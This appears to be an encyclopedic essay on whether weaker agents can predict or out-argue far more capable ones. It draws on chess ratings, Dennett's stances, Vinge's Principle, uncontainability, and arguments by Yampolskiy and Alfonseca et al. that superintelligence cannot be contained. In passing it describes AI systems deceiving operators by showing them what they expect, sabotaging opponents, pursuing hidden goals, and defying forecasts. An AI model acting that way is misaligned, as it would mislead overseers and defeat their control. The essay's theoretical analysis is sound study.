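# Predicting and out-arguing an agent much more intelligent than oneself

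## What it takes to predict or out-argue a stronger agent

Predicting an agent means working out in advance what it will do, or what will result from its actions. In philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. People predict agents of roughly their own ability all the time and mostly get it right. A much more intelligent agent is harder to predict because it may choose an action the predictor would never have considered, and harder to out-argue because it may produce an argument the listener cannot answer. The simplest example of this difficulty is playing chess against a strong computer, and a more complicated one is supervising a very capable AI system.

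### Intelligence as success at reaching goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized definitions from psychologists and other experts in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then formalized it mathematically. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's score in that environment is its expected total reward. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of its scores across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones.

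The word "expect" matters, as one of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only if he answers yes. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes, but he does not know that the questioner will shoot him if he says yes in the thirteenth. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it is the best one given what the player knows, and they attribute the survival of a dim player who says no to luck. An onlooker who knew about the gun, but forgot that the player did not, would wrongly predict that a sensible player would say no.

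The weighted sum has drawn criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to the quality of decisions but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a basis for the weights. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any weights will work, because for each scheme that gives a system a general intelligence of 3.56, there will be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. They are probably right, but we can ask who will win at chess or in an argument about tax law without a total score. The useful quantity is the capability gap, which is how much better one party is than another at a given kind of task.

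An agent that is much stronger in one domain may not be stronger in another. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. In some domains, greater intelligence gives no advantage over a competent human. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, clarifies the term with the example of tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence cannot beat a competent human because both can play perfectly. If the domain also includes the room where the two players sit, the superintelligence regains its advantage, because a machine set on winning might sabotage its opponent.

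Today's AI systems are very uneven by human standards. Chess programs beat every human player, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite feats such as absorbing vast amounts of text. They expect even the most capable systems to fail occasionally at tasks that look obvious, sometimes in the same domains where those systems show superhuman insight.

### What a rating gap means

Chess has an unusually good yardstick for a capability gap. Players carry a rating on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, and the difference between two ratings converts into a forecast of the result. If one player stands d points below the other, the weaker player can expect this score per game:

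expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) gives the weaker player's expected score as about 36% at a rating gap of 100 points and about 24% at 200. At 400 points the exponent is 1 and the expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points the exponent is 2 and the expected score is 1/101, just under 1%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The formula does not distinguish nine wins and 91 losses in a hundred games from eighteen draws and 82 losses, since both give a score of 9%. Regular club players are rated between 1200 and 1800 and grandmasters from about 2500 up, so 800 points is roughly the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster.

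The official table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), departs a little from the formula. It gives the weaker player an expected score of 8% at a gap of 400 points and zero above 735, though the zero reflects rounding to whole percentages. Real games don't fit the formula exactly either. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* looked at 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart and found that the stronger side scored 88.2%. The weaker players scored nearly 12%, somewhat more than either the table or the formula predicts.

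By 2014, chess programs on ordinary personal computers were rated markedly higher than any human, according to Regan and colleagues. They inferred a rating of about 3080 from the quality of the moves in a 2013 tournament between programs, at a time when fewer than fifty people in the world were rated above 2700.

An action is a particular step an agent takes, such as moving a bishop, and an outcome is the resulting state of the world, such as a lost game for the opponent. The Elo formula forecasts who will win without predicting any of the moves. A spectator can likewise be sure of the outcome with no idea what the agent will do. Vinge's Principle, the claim that one cannot reliably predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than oneself in a domain, applies only to actions.

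### How an agent chooses

Decision theory puts the choice of a goal-directed agent in one line. The agent takes the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σₒ P(o | a, I) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U is the agent's goal, written as a utility function that gives a higher number U(o) to outcomes the agent prefers more. I is the agent's information state, meaning everything it has observed, believes and has worked out when it acts. P(o | a, I) is the probability, given I, that o will follow if the agent does a. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes the same pattern more loosely, with an agent that models how likely Y is given X, then selects an X that makes Y likely.

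A game from Legg and Hutter shows how knowing an agent's goal but not its beliefs can lead to a wrong prediction. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins while a player guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so guessing 1 is worth 50 cents on average and guessing 0 or 2 is worth 25. But suppose the player has watched enough tosses to conclude that each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads now has a probability of 0.64, one head 0.32 and no heads 0.04, so the best guess is 2. The player's goal hasn't changed, but an observer who knows that he wants money and thinks the coins are fair will wrongly predict a guess of 1.

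To predict the action exactly, the predictor therefore needs three things. The first is the goal U, which in a trained AI system may differ from the score its makers trained it to raise. The second is the information state I, and how much knowing the goal helps when I is hidden is a separate problem. The third is enough computation to go through the available actions, estimate what would follow from each and find the best. In the coin game, this search covers three guesses. In chess, the goal and the board are both known, so nearly all the difficulty is in the search, which nobody can complete.

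Even all this may not be enough, because the formula describes an ideal agent, and a real one stops searching at some point. A predictor with unlimited computation could find the best move and still mispredict, because the agent missed it. Two actions may also be equally good, or so close that minor details decide between them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared the choices of chess programs across roughly 4.5 million positions from online games. The programs included Stockfish, which searches through lines of play and scores positions by rules that human experts wrote, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. The strongest versions tested picked the same move in only 47% of positions, though both programs play to win and have the whole board as input. Some of that disagreement must be error by one program or the other. Some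 of it comes from positions with several good moves. Consistent with this, every model the paper tested at predicting human play did better in positions where one move was much better than the next best.

### Three stances toward a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies a person might use to predict a chess computer's moves when playing against it, and called them stances.

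An opponent using the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the state of the machine's circuits, tracing the electrical input through to the printed reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be pointless. People mostly use the physical stance when something is broken or disconnected, for example to predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

Someone taking the design stance ignores the machine's physics and predicts its reply by following its program step by step, which works as long as the machine runs as its designers intended. This takes no talent for chess, but no human has the patience to execute every step of a strong program. A second computer could run a copy, but then that computer would be doing the predicting. Dennett judged that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict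 in this way.

The remaining method is the intentional stance. The opponent assumes that the machine is well designed for winning, attributes goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and information to it, and predicts that it will make the most rational move. Dennett claimed that treating the computer as though it had beliefs and desires works when no other method is manageable, whether or not it really has them. The goals and information are the same inputs that the choice formula uses, and the information can include much more than the position of the pieces. For example, a good prediction may depend on whether the machine has the information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead.

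Dennett acknowledged four ways such predictions can fail. The opponent may be wrong about the machine's goals or information. The goals and information may not single out one best move. The machine may have a flaw that makes it blunder where a rational player would not. Finally, the opponent may be worse than the machine at finding the best move, and this failure matters most against a stronger agent. Predicting that the machine will play the best move is nearly useless to someone who cannot identify that move, and anyone who could always identify it would play as well as the machine.

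Figures from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg allow a rough estimate of how well weaker players can predict a stronger one. The strongest version of Stockfish they tested chose the same move as players rated 1900 on the chess site Lichess about 41% of the time, and the same move as players rated 1100 about 36% of the time. Players who predict that the program will make the move they would make themselves might therefore be right about that often. This estimate is crude because these were mostly quick games, the players were trying to win rather than predict a computer's move, and many of the shared moves must be obvious recaptures. Still, players rated 1900 would win almost every game against players rated 1100, yet they agree with the program only about five percentage points more often. The most likely explanation is that most moves are easy and a few decide the game, in which case the weaker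 player's wrong predictions are mainly about those few.

A predictor who cannot name a stronger player's exact move can still narrow the options. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical chess position offers a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them, so the intentional stance shortens the list even when it cannot pick from it. However, the predictor draws up that list, and a much stronger player may choose a move the predictor had ruled out. The stance works better for coarser predictions. Dennett imagined a contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with someone who will stop for a bottle of wine and be home with the boss within the hour. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and that two people will get out,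 one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction through calculations that include how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away. The Earthling doesn't need to know about the intersection, because a competent driver who wants to get home will deal with whatever is there. But that driver is no cleverer than the person predicting him, and it is disputed whether the method works across a large capability gap.

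### Three things called out-arguing

"Out-arguing" a stronger agent can mean changing its mind, winning over an audience against it, or refusing to believe a falsehood it argues for. A person may manage one of these and fail at the others. Suppose an AI system with a superhuman command of engineering recommends a bridge design, and a town councillor objects.

If she mentions an old mine shaft that the survey left out and the system withdraws the design, she has changed its mind by adding to I in the choice formula. She could also have pointed out an error in the system's calculations. An appeal to the beauty of the valley, however well she puts it, will not persuade an agent whose U gives beauty no weight. A much stronger agent will leave fewer omissions and errors for her to point out, though better reasoning does not supply a fact that nobody has told it.

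She wins over the audience if the council votes against the design, even if the system is unmoved and the design is sound. Being right helps her only as far as the councillors can tell that she is. Her chances depend on the gap between her and the system in persuading those councillors, which is a different domain from bridge engineering.

Suppose a system falsely claims that a bridge will never need inspection. A listener resists the falsehood if she doesn't believe it, even if she can't say what is wrong with the system's argument. She can guarantee this by ignoring everything the system tells her, but then she will also reject its true warnings. A fair measure therefore has to count both the truths a listener rejects and the falsehoods she accepts.

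Skill with bridges does not by itself make the system persuasive. Arbital treats human psychology as a separate domain, in which a system with a good enough model of people could guess what its operators expect to see and show them that.

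## The view that results can be predicted but actions cannot

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with technologically amplified intelligence. He never wrote that sequel, and when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge decided that the problem was general, because a writer can extrapolate a technology only until it produces minds greater than the writer's own. He expected real history to reach the same point, which he called a singularity, and the world to pass beyond human understanding after it.

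Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account but does not go as far as he does. It accepts that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but denies that they can therefore know nothing about it. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of an agent's next action while being confident of the outcome it will reach. On this view, as an agent becomes more capable, an observer should become less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome.

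### Kasparov, Mr. G and the drive to the airport

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed much of this view in essays from 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, collected on the site Read the Sequences, he asked what he could mean by calling Garry Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player when he had no idea what Kasparov would play. He then imagined Kasparov facing a Mr. G, a grandmaster well short of the world title. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their levels apart. He could only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same guess for both in the same position.

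Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his forecast of any single move. It does change his forecast of the result, since he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win than to draw or lose. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of possible final positions, but it is still a real prediction because Mr. G might win and prove it wrong.

His everyday example is a ride to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict whether the friend driving will turn left or right at the next junction, but is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. Many predictions skip the intermediate steps. For example, if a coin shows heads and someone turns it over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each step. We could work out the coin's face at minute 37 the same way, whereas the passenger can predict only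 the destination and none of the turns. The passenger doesn't even need to know where the drive began, but does need to know that the friend wants to get them to the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

A companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, appeared on 24 October 2008. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, a later reading-group post, summarizes its point as a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes, which differs from the unpredictability of noise. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still held the view in 2025. Their *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replaces Kasparov with the program Stockfish 17. They write that they could not predict its moves against them but could easily predict the winner. They expect the same pattern with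 AI systems acting in the real world. As these systems get smarter, they will become harder to predict in detail but more certain to reach whatever they are steering toward.

### The Deep Blue argument

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides on computer chess. A spectator who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. A spectator who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all of its moves.

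Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to any domain too complicated for perfect play. The principle also applies to the people who built the machine. Once Deep Blue's programmers had written a program that played better chess than they did, they could no longer foresee its moves unaided. But they still understood that it chose moves by searching for lines leading to positions it scored highly, so they knew it would try to win.

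Like the programmers, an agent that designs its own successor has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will see or do. It can still reason in general terms, for example that whatever move the successor makes, it will have judged that move the most likely to win. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection and notes that theorists have only begun to formalize it.

### RandomBlue

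A forecast of moves can differ from a forecast of the result in a stranger way than the Kasparov example suggests. Arbital asks the reader to put probabilities on Deep Blue's possible moves at every turn. Even a forecaster who has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose can give each one 5%. That forecast is well calibrated, meaning that things given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows some chess will do better by putting most of the probability on a few sensible moves.

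A second player, RandomBlue, could pick each move by drawing at random from the forecaster's probabilities for Deep Blue. If the forecaster gave Deep Blue a 30% chance of castling, RandomBlue would castle 30% of the time. In any position, the forecaster assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, yet should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose that on each turn the forecaster puts 2% of the probability on moves that would in fact lose the game, because he can't rule them out. RandomBlue will avoid all such moves for 40 turns with probability 0.98^40, or about 45%, so it will probably make a losing move at some point. In the forecast of Deep Blue's moves, the 2% reflected the forecaster's own doubt about which moves were good, which Deep Blue does not share.

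People can hold both forecasts, even though the result of a game follows from its moves, because they can't calculate everything their move probabilities imply. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would multiply out those probabilities over every possible game, find that they described a weak player, and revise them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Stockfish. The rules of chess settle which moves win, but no human or program can work out everything that follows from the rules, and a stronger player knows more of it. The belief that Deep Blue is strong is partly a belief about consequences of the rules that the forecaster has not worked out, so the move probabilities cannot fully reflect it.

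A surprising move also means something different from each player. When RandomBlue makes a move that the forecaster thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad move, and the forecaster can expect to win sooner. When Deep Blue makes the same move, the forecaster should expect to lose sooner. Deep Blue picks a move only if it scores that move above every alternative, including the one the forecaster thought best, so it has probably found an advantage that the forecaster missed. A flaw in the forecaster's favourite would not be enough to explain the choice, because the surprising move also had to beat all the others.

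That inference depends on trusting the machine, and the trust should have limits. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that Deep Blue has broken down and is moving at random among 40 legal moves. It then makes a move that he thought a working Deep Blue had a 0.5% chance of making. A broken machine would make it 2.5% of the time, five times as often, so the chance of a breakdown rises to about 5%. After three such moves it passes 50%, unless the game is going well for the machine. An observer who treats every odd move as hidden brilliance, however many there are and however badly they turn out, is ignoring evidence of a breakdown.

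### Strategies an observer cannot contain

A forecaster can list the legal moves in chess, but in many other settings nobody can list the options. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when observers cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot sharply predict what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but fully containable in the room, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

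An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than its observers. A program that is less competent than people overall may still search among options that people find hard to think about, and Yudkowsky suspects that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things involve programs like this. If he is right, observers can't conclude that a program is smarter than they are just because it surprised them.

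In the weaker form of the condition, the observer fails to think of a strategy but would see its merit once someone described it. For a person of the tenth century, diverting a stream through a house to cool it might be such a strategy, but an air conditioner would not be. *Cognitive uncontainability* and a related entry, *Strong uncontainability*, both use this example. Even with an exact blueprint of the air conditioner, that person would have no reason to expect it to cool a room until someone explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it has options like this, which rely on facts the observer lacks.

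Both forms are more likely in a rich domain. *Rich domain* gives two conditions, both relative to a particular observer's intelligence. The space of options must be too large and irregular for the observer to search for all the best strategies, and the observer must not be able to rule things out easily from what they know about how the domain works. Chess on paper meets the first condition but largely fails the second, because a bishop can never leave its colour, however clever the player. Go is similar. A chess match in a real hall meets both, because it also involves spectators, referees and an opponent who might accept a bribe. The entry places formal tic-tac-toe at the narrow end of the scale, and the human brain, the internet and finally the whole world at the rich end.

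How often real agents would be strongly uncontainable is open to argument. *Strong uncontainability* cites the tenth century's failure to contain the twentieth, even though the people were biologically alike, and asks why the present generation should be the first to have the true laws of nature. It also cites human psychology, a complicated domain where people have kept finding unexpected ways to influence one another. As evidence on the other side, it cites domains whose rules people know very well. Chemistry, for example, gives good reason to think that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The entry treats the apparent absence of alien civilizations as weaker evidence on the same side, because that absence would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible.

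These arguments hardly conflict, because they concern different domains. The lead example also supports a prediction about results that doesn't depend on trusting the agent's ability. An observer can predict this failure without knowing the agent's plans.

### How much the argument rules out

The Deep Blue argument is sound, but it rules out only prediction that is complete, unaided and made in advance, which is less than people sometimes assume. A spectator who correctly predicted 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves but got the decisive one wrong might lose the game by playing the predicted moves. Being weaker than Deep Blue therefore shows only that the spectator would mispredict at least one important move.

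The argument also applies only when the advantage lies in choosing actions well. Anyone who knows the right chess move can make it, but knowing exactly which line a champion skier will take down a slope doesn't give someone the ability to ski it. If a system's advantage lies in speed, money or access to machinery, a weaker party might predict its actions in detail without gaining any of its power.

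"Unaided" matters because anyone with a copy of the program can give it the same position and get the same move. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry adds that a person could in theory carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, so perhaps the machine is merely faster than people. The distinction between faster and smarter hardly matters under a chess clock, and the principle still holds as a claim about what predictors can work out with their own resources in the time available. Outside chess, running a copy is also harder because it needs the same information as the original. For an agent that has been reading and observing for months, that is far more than the position of 32 pieces.

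Understanding a move afterwards is often much easier than finding it. A club player can see why each step of a grandmaster's combination worked once it is over. The air conditioner is a case where seeing the result isn't enough, but the householder would understand it once someone explained the missing physics. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence might have methods that nobody could explain to humans even afterwards, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The Deep Blue argument gives no reason to think such methods exist, since it concerns only what an observer can predict.

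Some moves a weaker player can predict with near certainty. Regan and colleagues call a position forcing when only one move prevents a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. Strong programs score that move far above the rest, and any reasonably skilled human is likely to find it too. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, puts this as a general rule: the wider the gap in value between the best move and any other, the more likely a strong human is to find it. He also gives a formula. If a player chooses the best move with probability p, then the chance of choosing a move that the program scores lower by δ is, in simplified form,

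p^(e^(βδ))

where β is a number that sets how sharply the player's choices respond to differences in value. Take a position with only two legal moves. If they are equally good, δ is zero, the exponent is 1 and each has a 50% chance. A gap that raises the exponent to 4 gives the better move about 72%, and one that raises it to 20 gives it about 89%. So one can expect a human's guesses about a stronger player to be good where the alternatives are terrible and poor where several moves look playable.

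### How often people and programs choose the same move

Researchers have measured how often human moves match those of chess programs, mainly to model human play or detect cheating. The figures are at best a rough guide to how well a person could predict a program's moves using their own judgement. The usual measure is the share of a player's moves that match the program's first choice. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, another set of slides on computer analysis of chess, pairs this with a looser measure that also counts moves the program scores as equally good.

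McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that their versions of Stockfish chose the same move as human players 33% to 41% of the time. The best figure for the self-taught program Leela was 46%, according to *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020), a summary of their paper, and it varied little with the strength of the humans. When Stockfish was made to search less deeply, so that it won about as often as the humans did, its moves matched theirs less often. A program can therefore get similar results to humans while choosing different moves, and some of the difficulty of predicting it must come from its being a different kind of player rather than a better one.

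Chess programs also change their preferred move as they search longer, so whether a human move counts as a match can depend on when the analyst stops the search. Regan began this work after the 2006 world championship match, when Vladimir Kramnik was accused of using the program Fritz 9, and he noticed the problem while trying to reproduce the evidence for the accusation.

None of the percentages above comes from grandmasters, who probably do better, since Stockfish's match rate rose steadily with the humans' rating. Suppose, generously, that a strong player could predict 55% of a top program's moves. Over 40 moves, roughly the length of a serious game, that is 22 correct predictions. If the chances are independent, the probability of predicting all 40 correctly is 0.55^40, or about 4 in 100 billion. Even at 90% per move, it would be only about 1.5%.

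Some moves are easier to predict than others, which can make a perfect run even less likely. If the player predicts the obvious half of the moves 90% of the time and the difficult half 20% of the time, the average is still 55%, but the chance of predicting 40 in a row falls to about 1 in 800 trillion. A game full of forced exchanges would be much easier to predict. None of this affects a forecast of the winner, which doesn't require predicting the individual moves.

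### What the forecast of results rests on

The airport example also shows where the view is most open to objection. The passenger is confident because he knows the friend's aim, his competence and his grasp of the city, and chess provides unusually good evidence of all three. The builders of a chess program make it play to win. Its ability is recorded in ratings, and Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3544 and world-championship level at 2800. If ratings earned against other programs are comparable with human ones, the Elo formula gives a champion an expected score of about 1.4% against it. Nothing off the board affects the result.

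Results may be harder to predict when a capable agent acts in the wider world. Its goal may be hard to establish, and it may have no record at tasks nobody has tried before. Other agents may oppose it, and physics may forbid what it wants. The claim that smarter agents are more certain to reach their goals assumes that a lack of intelligence is what stands in their way. More intelligence wouldn't help an agent call a fair coin toss, for example. And when two copies of Stockfish play each other, we can't predict which will win from knowing that both are superb players trying to win.

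Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that it was always conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a smarter system will more predictably reach *whatever* it is steering toward, but they don't claim to know what that is. Defenders could add that the evidence required is quite abstract. The passenger only needs grounds for thinking that the driver has a map of the city. An observer can also learn something before knowing the goal. In an Arbital example, people find an alien machine with superconducting cables and conclude that it distributes power efficiently, whatever the power is for. They infer this from what many different goals have in common. And if an agent's past actions have a result in common, an observer can guess that this result is the goal and expect more of it.

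The reply defends the view but makes it less useful, since "it will get there" tells very little to someone who doesn't know the destination. A goal guessed from past results may also mislead, because the same record can fit several goals that would lead to different results once the agent has new options. Some critics go further and offer proofs that even the results cannot be predicted, while others point to simple domains and handicap games in which the stronger party's win is far from certain. Even without these objections, doubt about the goal is a problem for the passenger, because if the friend secretly wants the passenger to miss the flight, greater driving skill makes that outcome more certain.

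## The view that even the results cannot be predicted

One reason to doubt forecasts of where an agent will end up is that we may not know its goal. Some critics have looked for a more basic reason in the nature of intelligence or the limits of computation. Their claimed proofs still leave room for some prediction of the results, but they should worry anyone who wants a guarantee.

### Yampolskiy's proof

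In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even knowing its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

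This argument extends the Deep Blue argument from chess to the whole world. Its conclusion is Vinge's Principle, which concerns actions. Yampolskiy accepts that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps, and that they can forecast those steps better than chance.

Whether being able to predict a superintelligence's decisions implies being equally smart, as the proof assumes, depends on what "smart" means. The inference works on Legg and Hutter's definition because an agent's score depends only on its actions. A person who could foresee every action the superintelligence would take, in every environment, and take the same actions would earn the same score. But, as with Deep Blue, the prediction has to be complete. Without contradiction, someone might foresee all of a superintelligence's decisions about running a power station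 but few of its other decisions.

The proof also applies only to predictions made without the agent's help. If a superintelligence publishes its plan for the power grid and follows it, an engineer who reads the plan can predict its decisions, though she could not have written the plan herself. Her prediction depends on the system's honesty, which the proof doesn't address.

Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is to expect surprise in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent. He suggests measuring surprise by how far an observation changes the predictor's beliefs. The chess figures give the rule little support, since weak players chose Stockfish's move almost as often as players who were much stronger.

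Another remark in the paper better supports extending the conclusion from actions to results. Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe, usually because of their side effects. An agent's goal may therefore determine only a small part of the outcome. The passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether the friend will hit a cyclist on the way. This hardly matters in chess, because nobody cares where the pieces end up, but people would care a great deal about what else a system changed while eradicating a disease. So even someone who knows the goal and trusts the agent's ability may be unable to predict most of what they care about. The difficulty is smaller if limiting side effects is part of the goal.

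In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that a method of control that worked there would also work in easier cases. But a proof that control is impossible in the worst case would not rule it out in easier ones. He grants that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, but he expects technology to produce the worst case eventually, and he thinks partial safety is worthless when humanity's survival is at stake.

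### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on computability theory, the study of which questions a program can answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. We could then write a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is that the program halts, and halts if the prediction is that it runs forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure is wrong about Contrary, so it cannot exist.

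Alfonseca and colleagues connect the question of safety to the halting problem. For any program T and input I, they define another program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then carries out a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. A perfect test for harm could be applied to HaltHarm to find out whether T halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect test for harm.

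The proof does not depend on a capability gap. A student could write HaltHarm in a few lines, and a more intelligent examiner would be no better at judging every version of it. To connect the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its instructions include at least one that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the problem of containing such a machine.

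*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written by Jaime Sevilla and John Burden for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but disputes its relevance. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about a particular one. For example, it is easy to predict what a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops will do. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though they have no method for settling every mathematical statement. Researchers have also proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

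Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about calculators in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Engineers build reliable calculators even though there is no general test for whether a program is a calculator. No such test exists because we could write a program that behaves as a calculator only if some other program halts.

CSER also rejects the added assumption. A person with pencil, paper and enough patience could carry out any program, but people almost never pick a program arbitrarily, because they have reasons for what they compute. Designers could likewise build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and it could still surpass people at every task they face.

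Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. Formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification, works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the world, so such restrictions would make it useless for that work. They also point to the busy beaver problem, which asks which machine with a given number of internal states leaves the most marks on a blank tape before halting. When they wrote, the answer for five states was unknown, though a candidate from 1989 ran for 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration confirmed the candidate in 2024. Enough effort can therefore solve particular cases, but no fixed method solves them all, and a five-state machine is tiny compared with any modern AI system.

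The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem. In the release, Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, gives the worry a practical form, saying that while a checking program is still running, its users can't tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain it. Operators could deal with this by setting a deadline and refusing to run any system that the checker hasn't cleared by then. Turing's result allows a checker that never clears a harmful program, provided that it also refuses some harmless ones. But such a checker might refuse nearly every system worth building.

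The theorem also depends on having no time limit. We can find out whether a program will do harm in its first trillion steps by simulating a trillion steps, though for a system that acts in the world, the simulation would have to include the world. Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for approximate methods with an arbitrarily small error rate. People already run billions of programs without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and Alfonseca and colleagues only doubt that this practical confidence will carry over to superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from how complex and adaptable such a system might be, and the halting problem adds little to it. CSER agrees that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and counts this as a serious source of risk.

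### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wanted an argument about particular intelligent systems, and about results. They imagine a target set of outcomes, such as all those in which humanity survives, and ask whether any procedure could establish in advance that a system's behaviour will lead to an outcome in the set. They accept that nobody needs to foresee every action, but they regard most appeals to a known goal as circular. Their argument runs:

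1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety predictor existed for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects safety.
3. So no such predictor exists.

The first premise concerns prediction before the agent has weighed the reasons. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't prove it but rely on its intuitive plausibility. They don't deny that deliberation is a physical process. An outsider who knew enough about someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But predicting the choice from brain states would take far more computation than making it, so the person choosing couldn't use this method as a shortcut to a decision.

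The first premise is much less plausible for features of a decision than for the decision itself. A woman choosing from a list of vegetarian restaurants may not know where she will eat, but she can be certain that the restaurant will be vegetarian. Predicting safety requires only this sort of knowledge, since the target set may contain a huge variety of outcomes. Defenders of the argument could reply that the woman might throw the list away, and that a highly intelligent agent could likewise reconsider any limit its designers had set. No feature of its decision would then be certain until it had finished thinking. The premise therefore holds in the form the argument needs only if designers cannot put any safety limit beyond the agent's reach, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't show.

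Turing's proof gives the premise some support. An agent built like Contrary reads a forecast of what it will choose and then does the opposite, so any forecast it sees will be wrong. But an agent that isn't trying to defy the forecast can read that it will choose a safe option and then choose one.

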